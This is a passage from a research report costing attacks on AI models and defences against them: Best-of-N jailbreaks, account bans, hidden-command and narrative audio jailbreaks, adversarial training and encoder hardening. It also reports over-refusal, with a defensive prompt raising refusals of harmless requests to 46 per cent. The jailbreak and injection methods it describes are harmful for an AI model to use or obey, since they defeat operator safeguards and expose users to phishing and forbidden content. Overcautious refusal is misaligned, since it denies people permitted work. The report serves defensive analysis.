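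Avoiding flagged queries can also be too expensive. Another redesigned attack cut them from 953 to about 610 but needed roughly 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. That adds about $1,700 in fees, or $5 for each flagged query avoided. If seven flagged queries use up an account, the redesign saves money only when an account is worth more than $35. Eykholt and colleagues doubt that even the attacks with fewer flagged queries would go unnoticed, since a few hundred are enough to alert a defender.

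### Trying until something works

Jailbreaks computed on other models rarely transfer, so querying the deployed model matters more to an attacker who wants to bypass a safeguard. The simplest method is Best-of-N, in which the attacker sends random variations of one forbidden request until the model complies. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, gradients or confidence scores. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 159 harmful requests, varying the spelling and capitals of written requests, the lettering and background of requests shown as images, and the speed, pitch and background noise of spoken ones.

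For all three kinds of input, the share of requests that succeeded within N attempts roughly followed

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b),

where researchers fit a and b separately for each model and kind of input. With text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 41 per cent of requests within 100 attempts and 78 per cent within 10,000. Those two points imply that a is about 3.2 and b about 0.28, which gives 62 per cent at 1,000 attempts and 88 per cent at 100,000. The attacker's bill can grow a hundredfold while the success rate less than doubles, because the easy requests succeed early.

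The table shows the cost of one request, calculated from the earlier unit prices and an assumed tenth of a cent for a short text exchange. The last column gives the success rates that Hughes and colleagues measured on versions of GPT-4o.

| Input | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | $0.10 | $10 | 89% within 10,000 |
| Image | $1 | $100 | 56% within 7,200 |
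| Audio, one minute | $2 | $200 | 71% within 7,200 |

A spoken request usually lasts a few seconds, so the audio bill would be much lower if the provider charged by length. Hughes and colleagues report spending $9 on 100 text attempts with GPT-4o. The $9 probably covers 100 attempts at each of the 159 requests, since 9 cents for one short exchange would be implausibly high. If so, it is consistent with the assumed price.

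All the amounts are upper limits, because the attacker stops at the first success. For images on GPT-4o, 7,200 attempts cost at most $72, which comes to at most $129 per success, counting failed attacks. Combining the method with other jailbreaks can make it much cheaper. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding many examples of compliance cut the text attempts needed for a 74 per cent success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

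The attacker also has to find the harmful answer among thousands of refusals. Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4o for this and checked its selections by hand. When they sent successful inputs again, the models complied only 30 per cent of the time for text, 25 per cent for images and 15 per cent for audio. This unreliability hardly matters to an attacker who needs one answer, but it makes a jailbreak harder to share or sell.

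These models date from 2024, and their success rates are a poor guide to those of current models, although *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) has since applied the method to ten audio models. The shape of the curve should hold for longer, but researchers now dispute what that shape is. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) found on five small open text models that the exponent rises as N grows, so long attacks succeed more often than a fixed power law predicts. The original data fit this finding. Hughes and colleagues could forecast success at 7,200 or 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000 with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, but their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out weakest.

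In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a large share of the requests never succeeded in 100 attempts, and the curve fitted better when it included a group of requests with no chance of success. But 100 attempts are too few to show whether such requests are impossible or only hard. A request that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of failing all of the first 100. This matters to an operator because, if none of the requests are impossible, an attacker could eventually succeed with all of them for a few hundred dollars.

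### What limits and bans add

Query fees alone will not stop many attackers, so the operator's rules on accounts matter more. A rate limit alone mostly slows an attack. In 2019, Google's image service allowed 1,800 queries a minute, so an attacker could make 10,000 in under six minutes. With a limit of 1,000 a day, the same number would take ten days or require ten accounts. That limit would also block honest customers with large batches of images, unless the operator exempted them.

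Bans add far more to the cost than fees do, because almost every Best-of-N attempt is an openly forbidden request. Suppose an operator closes an account after seven refusals and a replacement costs $5. Then 100 attempts use up 15 accounts, which cost $75, and 10,000 attempts use up 1,429 accounts, which cost about $7,100. The fees for the same attempts with images are $1 and $100.

The timing of the ban also matters, because an attacker who is banned immediately learns which query caused it. Chen and colleagues suggested closing accounts only at preset query counts, each 10 per cent higher than the last. They estimate that this reveals little about the detector and that their best attack would still need about 88 accounts, compared with 97 under immediate bans.

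Mistaken bans harm honest users. If the operator wrongly flags one image in a thousand, a customer who sends 100 images a month will almost never collect the seven flags that lead to a ban. A business that sends 10,000 can expect ten, and would lose its account in most months. Counting flags as a share of queries would help that business, but not the owner of a security camera, whose mistaken flags come in clusters. It would also let an attacker dilute violations with harmless pictures.

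The attacker's bill therefore depends heavily on the price of an account. Chen and colleagues assumed that a credit card, phone number or fee would make each account costly to replace, while Feng and colleagues considered the cost minimal because attackers can create fake accounts in bulk. Neither group measured the cost. Suppose an identity check raises the price of an account from $5 to $20. The 12-account attack on the nudity filter then costs $240 instead of $60, and 10,000 Best-of-N attempts cost about $28,600 in accounts. If the check costs $1 per customer in fees and lost sign-ups, it costs a service with 100,000 customers $100,000. Checking only customers who have drawn a few flags would be much cheaper, but it would let the attacker make some attempts on every new account before being checked.

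## The cost of attacks through audio

Computing an attack on a recording takes more chip time than computing one on a picture. That chip time cost about 50 cents to $11 in the published cases, and the attacker usually needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one. A cheaper method is to repeat a refused request in another voice or as part of a story, which may get the model to comply. On open models, this costs 3 to 13 cents per success.

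### How sound differs from pictures

A recording has no fixed size. A minute of sound contains roughly three to six times as many numbers as the pictures discussed above, and a meeting may last an hour. An attacker can choose to alter just a few seconds of the recording, but an operator who wants to screen it has to process all of it.

An attacker who interferes with a live conversation must also play each sound before hearing the words it will mix with. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) describes an attack that uses a language model to predict the upcoming speech. An attacker who prepares a file in advance avoids this problem.

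The operator also has little time. People expect a spoken reply within about a second, so a half-second check that would hardly matter for an uploaded picture would make a conversation awkward. A check that needs the complete request cannot begin until the speaker has finished.

Compression gives the operator some protection at no extra expense. Phone networks, messaging apps and streaming services discard detail that listeners hardly notice, and ordinary perturbations consist largely of such detail. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) tested perturbations after compression with Opus, a format common in internet calls and voice messages. Ordinary perturbations succeeded at most 26 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had allowed for compression when computing them. The researchers then computed perturbations inside the compressed representation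 of a neural codec, a compression program built from neural networks. These succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time on average at moderate compression, and many also survived MP3 and AAC, which the researchers had not used when computing them. Both versions used the same optimisation procedure, so the improvement came mainly from a better method rather than greater resources. The researchers had access to the target models' weights and delivered every file digitally.

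An attack played through a loudspeaker has to work even after the loudspeaker, the room's echoes and the microphone have changed the sound in ways that the attacker cannot predict exactly. The attacker also has to get a loudspeaker near the victim's device, or persuade the victim to play the recording.

### Preparation times in dollars

Three studies report how long their attacks took to compute. The table uses the H100's price of $2.95 an hour for every chip. This overstates the cost of the L40 and the RTX 6000 Ada, smaller NVIDIA chips that normally rent for less.

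| Attack | Time and hardware | Cost | Weights needed | Deployed services tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhisperInject, one forbidden request | 10–15 minutes, one H100 | $0.49–$0.74 | Whole model | None |
| AudioHijack, 1-minute recording | 32 minutes, two L40s | $3.15 | Whole model | Microsoft and Mistral, with other recordings |
| AudioHijack, 10-minute recording | 107 minutes, two L40s | $10.52 | Whole model | As above |
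| Universal perturbation, 1,000 steps | 2 minutes 2 seconds, one RTX 6000 Ada | $0.10 | Encoder only | None |
| The same, computed through the whole model | 7 minutes 28 seconds, one RTX 6000 Ada | $0.37 | Whole model | None |

None of the three studies played its attack through the air.

WhisperInject, from *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), produces a recording in which people hear a harmless question about the weather but the model answers a forbidden request. The attacker first searches for a harmful answer that the target model itself is likely to give, then alters the harmless recording until the model gives that answer. During the search, a commercial model scores six candidate answers at each of up to 100 steps. At a tenth of a cent per score, the scoring costs up to 60 cents, which could double the cost of the attack.

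Across five open models, the attack succeeded on 46, 59 or 75 per cent of 100 test requests, depending on which automated judge the researchers used. The chip time therefore costs between 66 cents and $1.59 per success. Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards by retraining a private copy, so an attack recording is worth paying for mainly when the target is a copy of the model that someone else runs.

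*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AudioHijack, a method for altering a recording that someone else will later give to an assistant. The method optimizes the change over many possible user instructions at once and disguises it as natural echo. On 13 open models, average success with user instructions it had not been optimized on ranged from 79 to 96 per cent, depending on what the attacker wanted the model to do.

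The timing test used the smallest of these models, with 2 billion parameters, and aimed only to make the model behave as if it could not hear. The attack altered just 15 seconds of each recording. Lengthening the recording from one minute to ten raised the computing time by a factor of 3.3, because the model still had to process the unaltered part. The success rate fell from 97 to 58 per cent, but altering 30 seconds instead of 15 brought it back to 89 per cent. If 100 users gave the same recording to their assistants, each success would cost about 3 cents for the one-minute version and 18 cents for the ten-minute version with 15 altered seconds.

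Some audio models first convert sound into tokens from a fixed list, which makes the attack harder to compute. AudioHijack needed 3,000 steps on these models instead of 2,000. It succeeded only 15 to 42 per cent of the time on SpeechGPT, which has 1,000 sound tokens, but worked well on two models with more than 16,000. A short list therefore seems to give some protection. In *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn that this conversion can discard acoustic cues that matter for safety.

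### Reusing one perturbation

The universal perturbations in the table come from *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025). Ziv, Lapid and Sipper chose a spoken command, such as "Unlock the door", and computed one perturbation that makes the encoder's output for almost any recording resemble its output for that command. Leaving out the 7-billion-parameter language model cut the computing time by a factor of 3.7 and halved the memory required.

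The full attack ran for 30,000 steps, which takes 61 minutes and costs $3.00 at the measured speed. Running the same number of steps through the whole model would cost $11.01. The resulting perturbation worked on 73 to 93 per cent of unseen recordings, depending on the command. An attacker who added it to 1,000 recordings would pay less than half a cent per success before any API fees.

The $3.00 figure may be too low, because the timed steps were too fast to have processed more than one recording each, but every update to the perturbation combined 64 recordings. If the full run had 30,000 such updates, it cost about $190. All of these results come from one open model.

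Reusing a perturbation may give the attack away, because a perturbation that is always present also affects ordinary requests. In *GRM*, Wang, Na and colleagues (2026) computed universal jailbreaks for four open models and varied how many frequencies they altered. Altering more frequencies made the models' transcriptions worse but did not consistently make the jailbreak more effective. With a selected set of frequencies, the attack succeeded 88 per cent of the time on average and did less damage to ordinary use. These perturbations alter the frequency chart that the encoder receives, so an outsider who can only send recordings would first have to turn the altered chart back into sound.

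### From open models to deployed services

Chen and colleagues tested AudioHijack on three deployed voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, using recordings that had worked on their own copies of open models. Two of the agents ran models closely matching those copies, and the attack succeeded 52 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on its aim. The third agent had the same audio encoder as one of the copies but a larger language model, and success fell to between 14 and 65 per cent, with the lowest rate for making the agent give out a particular phishing link. If each recording cost $3.15 and the attacker used it once, a success would cost about $3 at the 98 per cent rate and $22 at the 14 per cent rate.

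All three services had closely related open models, which many commercial models lack. *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a jailbreak made it more effective on the open model Qwen2-Audio but had no effect on Google's Gemini. The researchers then spent a lot of time handcrafting combinations of text and sound for each model. At the assumed $1,000 a day, one day of this work costs as much as the chip time for more than 300 one-minute AudioHijack recordings.

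### Ten open models compared

An attacker without access to a model's weights can instead change how a request sounds or is worded. The May 2026 study *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* measured how often such attacks succeed and how long they take. The researchers turned 100 harmful requests into synthetic speech and sent them to ten open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They then repeated the attacks with two defences: a guard model called VoiceShield, and a defensive prompt, which is a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

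| Attack | Seconds per request, no defence | Success, no defence | Success with guard | Success with defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 3.3 | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Explicit jailbreak instructions | 10.7 | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Narrative framing | 11.9 | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request placed among harmless ones | 11.2 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| 20 acoustic variations | 74.8 | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
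| 20 signal changes | 58.5 | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average | | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

Narrative framing turns the request into a role-play. Acoustic variation is a form of Best-of-N that changes the language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed of the voice. Signal changes alter an existing recording, for example by shifting its pitch or adding noise.

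Acoustic variation had the highest success rate, but narrative framing cost less per success. At the H100's price, the 74.8 seconds of chip time for acoustic variation costs 6 cents, and the 11.9 seconds for narrative framing costs 1 cent. Counting failed attempts, a success costs about 13 cents with acoustic variation and 3 cents with narrative framing. These figures are rough because most of the models ran on two gaming cards and the times include judging the answers. An attacker who has many requests and doesn't mind which ones succeed would do better with narrative framing. An attacker who needs the answer to one particular request may have to pay for acoustic variation as well.

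The 45.8 per cent figure also overstates how much the sound of a voice matters. Only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English, and the rest were translations into nine other languages. Some of the attacks may have succeeded because models refuse less reliably in those languages.

Success rates varied more between models than between attacks. Narrative framing succeeded 86 per cent of the time on Voxtral-Small, which has 24 billion parameters, and 9 per cent of the time on MOSS-Audio-4B. But MOSS-Audio-4B also refused 56 per cent of the harmless requests before the researchers added any defence.

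### What the two defences cost

VoiceShield added 0.136 seconds to each request, which is acceptable even in conversation and costs about a hundredth of a cent in chip time. It stopped nearly all explicit jailbreak instructions but hardly affected the acoustic search. One likely reason is that the attacker gets 20 chances to find a version that both the guard and the model accept.

The defensive prompt worked much better and needed no extra model. It cut average success from 24.5 to 6.4 per cent when plain requests sent without any attack are included, and from 28.0 to 7.7 per cent when they are not. But with the prompt, the models refused 46.1 per cent of harmless requests, up from 17.1 per cent.

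Most of the operator's cost therefore comes from refusals. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests like those in the test. Running the guard costs $111, or $1,110 with the earlier tenfold allowance for idle hardware and inefficient code. The guard also causes 136,000 additional refusals, which cost $136,000 if the business loses $1 on each. The defensive prompt costs almost nothing to run but causes 290,000 additional refusals. Running the guard would cost more than its false refusals only if each one cost the business less than a cent.

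Real customers would probably get fewer refusals, because the test requests come from a safety benchmark and include sensitive subjects such as drugs and violence. If such requests made up 1 per cent of the traffic and the defences did not affect the rest, a million requests would produce 1,360 additional refusals with the guard and 2,900 with the prompt. At $1 each, the guard's additional refusals would cost slightly more than its computing.

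Response times can hide this cost. The defensive prompt made the models reply faster, mainly because they gave shorter answers and refusals. But out of 200 requests sent without an attack, the number that all ten models answered fell from 23 to 2.

Defensive prompts also give little protection against a computed perturbation. When Chen and colleagues warned a model about hidden instructions and gave it examples, AudioHijack's success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points for most of the attacker's aims. Asking the model to review its own answers detected only 28 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of harmless recordings.

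A better detector measured how much the model's answer depended on the recording rather than on the user's instruction. It found 93 per cent of attacks, and 98 per cent of its alarms were correct. It uses numbers that the model computes anyway, so it should add little computation, but only someone with access to the model's internals can run it. When the attack was adapted to make the answer depend less on the recording, the detector found 69 per cent of attacks, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

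### Commercial services, live speech and rooms

The comparison of ten models leaves out commercial voice services, live conversation and audio played aloud in a room. Other studies from 2026 partly fill these gaps, but they give success rates rather than costs.

Spoken stories also work on commercial models, at least on older ones. In *Now You Hear Me* (2026), a narrative jailbreak succeeded on 55 to 67 per cent of requests to GPT-4o Realtime when spoken, depending on the test set, and on 40 to 44 per cent when written. Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with 86 to 89 per cent of the spoken requests. Narrative recordings in the ten-model comparison lasted about 25 seconds, which would cost less than a cent to send at the assumed 2 cents a minute. At the lowest spoken success rate, 55 per cent, each success would cost about 1.5 cents in fees.

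Live attacks don't always require optimisation. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed hidden commands into a user's speech, using synthetic voices and standard sound processing to make the commands inaudible or hard to understand. They did not need the weights of any of the 11 agents they tested. Gemini 3 Pro followed the hidden commands 69.1 per cent of the time on average, in a test environment with simulated tools. The researchers also played commands through the air at different distances and angles, and some worked on a commercial phone with a built-in AI agent. They caution that these physical results apply only to the devices and settings they tested.

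The computing for such an attack costs almost nothing, but someone has to place a loudspeaker within range of the victim. Waiting nearby for an hour would cost $125 at the assumed expert rate, though the job may not need an expert. A file on a website can reach thousands of assistants without this expense.

Attackers can also use their own voices. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a small test in which three people read 20 harmful requests aloud. When they sounded panicked, 25 of the 60 recordings produced harmful answers. Playing recordings through the air worked less often than sending them as files, though the counts were incomplete. GPT-4o was more resistant to emotional delivery, complying in 15 of 95 cases (about 16 per cent), compared with about 2 per cent for neutral versions of the same words.

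Defending against attacks in live speech is harder than checking each request once. Liu and colleagues' method separates overlapping voices and checks whether they belong to the same speaker. It detected up to 96 per cent of attacks but caused more false alarms when many people were talking. Researchers have also begun to design defences for models that listen and speak at the same time, as in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026).

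Checking speech continuously would add to an operator's costs. By a rough calculation, a guard as fast as VoiceShield, run once a second, would use about 8 seconds of chip time per minute of conversation. That would cost 0.7 cents, a third of the assumed price of the audio itself, although processing several conversations together would reduce it. If the guard wrongly raised an alarm in one check out of a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would also interrupt 45 per cent of harmless ten-minute conversations.

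## The cost of training a model to resist

Unlike guard models and account bans, adversarial training changes the model's own weights so that perturbations have less effect. The operator pays for the computing once, before deployment, and the cost is modest for an image encoder. The larger drawback is that the hardened model makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

### Training on the worst case

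Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the model's average error small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small after an attacker has changed every picture in the most damaging way that ε allows:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and f the model with weights θ. L measures the model's error, so the attacker wants it high.

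Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent. They repeat the attack at every update, because the worst perturbation for the old weights may not be the worst for the new ones. An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass. An update with a K-step attack takes K + 1 such pairs, K to find the perturbation and one to update the weights. Training with ten steps, a common choice in research, therefore takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

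Counting operations gives a slightly lower multiple. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put each update in their ten-step procedure at the equivalent of 27 forward passes, nine times the three needed for ordinary training. The attack steps need only the half of the backward pass that concerns the picture, so ten steps take the equivalent of 20 forward passes instead of 30. The attack also needs one forward pass on the clean picture, for comparison. The update itself takes the remaining six because its loss depends on the model's outputs for both the clean and the perturbed picture.

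### Cheaper versions

"Free" adversarial training uses each backward pass both to improve the perturbation and to update the weights. "Fast" adversarial training uses only one attack step, which cuts the compute from eleven times that of ordinary training to two times.

One-step training is faster than multi-step training but protects the model less. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), one-step training on pictures of traffic signs took 9 minutes, and the resulting model classified 67.8 per cent of attacked pictures correctly. The best multi-step training took about an hour and reached 77.6 per cent.

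One-step training can also fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that, with ε at 12/255, two one-step methods produced models that were right on 62 and 80 per cent of ordinary pictures but on none of the attacked ones. Such a model resists the one-step attack it was trained on, so only a stronger attack exposes the failure. Two modified one-step methods avoided this failure, and their models were right on 30 to 32 per cent of attacked pictures.

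A third approach, used in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), is to do most of the training on small pictures with weak attacks, then finish briefly at full size with three attack steps. In a trial on a smaller model, shrinking the pictures to 112 by 112 pixels cut computation by three quarters and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on ordinary pictures and 2 points on attacked ones. Using one attack step instead of three in the long first stage halved computation again without reducing robustness.

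### What more computing buys

Two studies tested how far larger training budgets could raise a model's resistance. Both used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, with ε at 8/255. They measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures a model still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models for *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, using more than 10,000 GPU-hours. They varied the model's size, the number of attack steps, the loss and the use of synthetic pictures. The best model reached a robust accuracy of 60.14 per cent. Robust accuracy grew in proportion to computing raised to the power 0.01, so ten times the computing would raise it from 60 to about 61.4 per cent. They note that ordinary training gains far more from extra computing.

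Their formula predicts no plateau, but it is based on training runs whose amounts of computing differed by a factor of only about a hundred. The training recipe also mattered more than the amount of computing. They repeated a published recipe with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58 per cent and got 59.92 per cent. Their formula implies that closing that gap without changing the recipe would take several hundred times as much computing.

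Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a law with a floor:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures. The fit used more than 200 training runs and indicated that the previous best model was too large for its training data. A model less than a third its size, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, did about a point better. The study's largest model reached 73.71 per cent, three points above the previous record.

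They predict that robust accuracy on a benchmark of tiny pictures will level off near 90 per cent, and that getting there would take about 10^30 operations. At $2.05 per 10^18 operations, that would cost about $2 trillion. Their best model took a little over 10^21 operations, or a few thousand dollars at the same rate.

The best robust accuracy has hardly improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 models from RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard, whose newest entry dates from 2024. The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.28 per cent. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it was 62.12 per cent with ε at 4/255.

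The best published ImageNet result appears to be higher than the leaderboard's. Wang and colleagues reported 71.0 per cent in 2024, using about 15 times the computing of the previous best model and more than a billion web pictures. That is a much larger gain from extra computing than the CIFAR-10 studies would suggest, probably because the training data was also more varied.

Bunzel mainly examines how much accuracy these models lose on ordinary pictures. On average, they were 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on the benchmark, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

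### Pictures that mislead people too

Part of the predicted plateau comes from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best model got wrong and showed them to three members of their own team and to GPT-4. They classed 727 as invalid, because at most one of the four gave the original label and no person gave it with confidence. In 39 per cent of the invalid pictures, the perturbation had turned one recognisable thing into another, and most of the people made the same mistake as the model.

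If people classified all the other test pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would be about 90 per cent, close to the plateau. A model with perfect robust accuracy would then have to give labels that people reject, so 100 per cent is the wrong target for an operator to pay for. Models still have room to improve, since the best one reached only 79.49 per cent after the researchers removed the invalid pictures.

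Three colleagues looking at tiny pictures are weak evidence for the exact figure. Other researchers have also misled people with larger photographs, most easily when they computed the perturbation on a hardened model. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of hardened ImageNet classifiers, reports that resistance to attack doesn't make a model sort pictures as people do.

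### Hardening only the encoder

Operators of vision-language models can harden only the image encoder, which is cheaper than training the whole system on attacked pictures. A method called FARE perturbs each picture and trains the encoder to produce nearly the same vectors that the original encoder produced for the clean picture. The language model needs no retraining because it still receives the kind of input it was trained on. A related method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match attacked pictures with the right text labels.

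Suppose training an encoder with 304 million parameters to resist attacks takes two passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, with a ten-step attack on each picture. The training would take about 10^19 operations and cost about $20. If the code is as inefficient as the attack code discussed earlier, the cost would be about $500.

Full training costs far more. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on attacked pictures from the start, which took about a week on 256 Google TPU v4 chips. After adjusting for the chips' rated speeds, that is roughly 12,000 H100-hours, or $35,000. They then trained the combined model to answer questions about attacked pictures, using 32 small NVIDIA chips for a day and a half. This stage adds $3,400 at the H100's hourly price, which is too high for these chips.

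The table shows the results on questions about pictures and on an attack meant to make the model produce an exact sentence. The attacker had the model's weights.

| Model | Correct, ordinary pictures | Correct, ε = 4/255 | Correct, ε = 8/255 | Exact-sentence attack succeeds, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| TeCoA, hardened at 4/255 | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% | 26.7% |
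| FARE, hardened at 4/255 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% | 65.0% |
| Full training, second stage at 4/255 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% | 20.0% |
| Full training, second stage at 8/255 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% | 3.3% |

The fully trained models seem to do better on ordinary pictures partly because they have a larger encoder and receive larger pictures. In another test, they scored 2.5 and 7.2 points lower than an ordinary model that received pictures of the same size.

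Light adversarial training reduced accuracy more on tasks unlike its training data. FARE lowered accuracy on reading text in pictures from 37.0 to 26.2 per cent. In a separate test of the encoder alone, accuracy on satellite photographs fell from 62.6 to 18.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that brief training on ImageNet makes the encoder too specialised. An operator whose customers upload receipts or maps would need to test accuracy on those images, because an ImageNet score might not reflect the loss.

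### Extra reasoning after hardening

A hardened encoder may also make run-time reasoning a more useful defence. Longer reasoning barely helped commercial models against the transfer attacks described earlier. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that this is because reasoning helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked picture, which depends on how closely the picture resembles its training data.

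The test used 200 pictures that other researchers had perturbed using surrogate models, with ε at 16/255. Each model chose among 30 labels, with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Clean, no reasoning | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, no reasoning | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Lightly hardened | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
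| Fully hardened | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Only the hardened models' gains on attacked pictures were statistically significant, but the ordinary model gained 6.5 points and the lightly hardened one 9.5, a difference of only six pictures. InternVL 3.5, an open reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, provides better evidence. Letting it reason for thousands of tokens made it significantly more robust only after McDonald and colleagues had lightly hardened its encoder. Larger size did not make up for a lack of hardening, since two unhardened models with 72 and 90 billion parameters gained little from reasoning on attacked pictures.

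In another test, the attacker had the weights, and the defender used extra computing to repeat an instruction that contradicted the attacker's aim. With ε at 64/255, five repetitions raised the steps needed for a successful attack from 25 to 63 on the fully hardened model, but only from 6 to 7 on the ordinary one. The lightly hardened model benefited more when the researchers lowered ε to 16/255. Even the largest increase, 38 steps, costs an attacker only about a quarter of a cent at the earlier estimate of 7 cents per thousand steps.

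Reasoning also adds a recurring cost. Generating 2,000 extra tokens for each of 10 million images a month costs $2,400 to $7,000, at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens.

### How many attacks justify the bill

Labour again costs more than chips. If light hardening takes 20 days of expert work and full training takes 60, they cost about $20,500 and $98,400. For $20,500, an attacker could compute about 53,000 adversarial images at 39 cents each, or 1.4 million at 1.5 cents. Whether the defence is worth buying depends instead on the harm each prevented attack would have done and on the extra mistakes the hardened model makes.

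In the 30-label test without reasoning, light hardening lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 8 percentage points, and full hardening lowered it by 7.5. A service that processes 10 million images a month would make 9.6 million more mistakes a year with light hardening, or 9 million more with full hardening. If each mistake costs the business one cent, that adds $96,000 or $90,000 a year. The table shows how many successful attacks the defence would have to prevent in a year to pay for itself.

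| Cost to recover | Harm of $1 per attack | Harm of $100 | Harm of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light hardening, training bill only ($20,500) | 20,500 | 205 | 3 |
| Light hardening, with mistakes ($116,500) | 116,500 | 1,165 | 12 |
| Full training, training bill only ($98,400) | 98,400 | 984 | 10 |
| Full training, with mistakes ($188,400) | 188,400 | 1,884 | 19 |

Hardening stops only some attacks, so attackers would have to make more than 1,165 attempts before it prevented 1,165 successes. The lightly hardened model was right on 56 per cent of attacked pictures and the ordinary one on 38 per cent, so hardening prevented about 18 errors per 100 attacks. At that rate, the defence would pay for itself after about 6,500 attacked pictures, which would cost the attackers between $100 and $2,500 to compute. Those pictures would make up one in 18,000 of the year's images.

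If a successful attack does no more harm than an ordinary mistake, light hardening is worthwhile only when more than about 31 per cent of all pictures are hostile, because below that level it causes more errors than it prevents. The threshold for the small-image classifier discussed earlier was 17 per cent. Light hardening therefore suits a service where a few misread pictures could cause serious losses, but makes little sense for one that captions holiday photographs. An operator who replaces the encoder every few months would also have to pay for the training again each time.

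### Other sizes and kinds of change

The break-even figures depend on attackers staying within the limits the operator trained for, which attackers have no reason to do. In the exact-sentence test, the attack never succeeded on the FARE and TeCoA models at 4/255, the ε used in their training. At 16/255, it succeeded 65 per cent of the time on FARE and 26.7 per cent on TeCoA. A larger ε requires no extra computing from the attacker, but training for it reduces the model's ordinary accuracy more. Raising ε from 4/255 to 8/255 in the second stage of full training lowered the share of correct answers on ordinary pictures from 73.8 to 69.5 per cent.

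Protection can also fail when the attacker changes the picture in a way that training didn't cover. Training with ε at 8/255 allows only a slight change to each pixel, so it never includes a picture in which 20 pixels change from black to white and the rest stay the same. Limits on the total size of the change leave similar gaps. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that a CIFAR-10 model hardened under such a limit kept only about 8 to 14 per cent accuracy against several attacks that altered 20 pixels.

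Larger-scale training narrows these gaps but does not close them. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* trained an ImageNet model only against small changes to every pixel. The model kept 70.4 per cent accuracy under one limit on the total change, nearly as much as under the limit used in training. It kept 46.7 per cent under another such limit, which allows larger changes to fewer pixels.

An operator can train against several kinds of change at once, but each kind needs its own inner attack. With three kinds and ten steps for each, every update takes 31 pairs of forward and backward passes, compared with 11 for a single kind. This training would still not protect against an attacker who writes legible instructions into the picture. When Wang and colleagues attacked their own hardened models at 16/255, the perturbations began to contain parts of the target sentence as visible text.

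## The cost of checking and cleaning every input

An operator can also check or clean each input before the model answers. This needs no retraining, but the operator pays for it on every request, while attackers pay only for their attacks. Suppose a service receives 10 million images a day, 100 of them adversarial. At 40 cents per image including the API fee, the highest estimate so far, the attackers spend $40 a day. A defence that adds a tenth of a cent per image costs the operator $10,000 a day.

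The table shows the computing bill for four kinds of defence at this service.

| Defence | What it does | Added delay | Computing per day |
|---|---|---|---|
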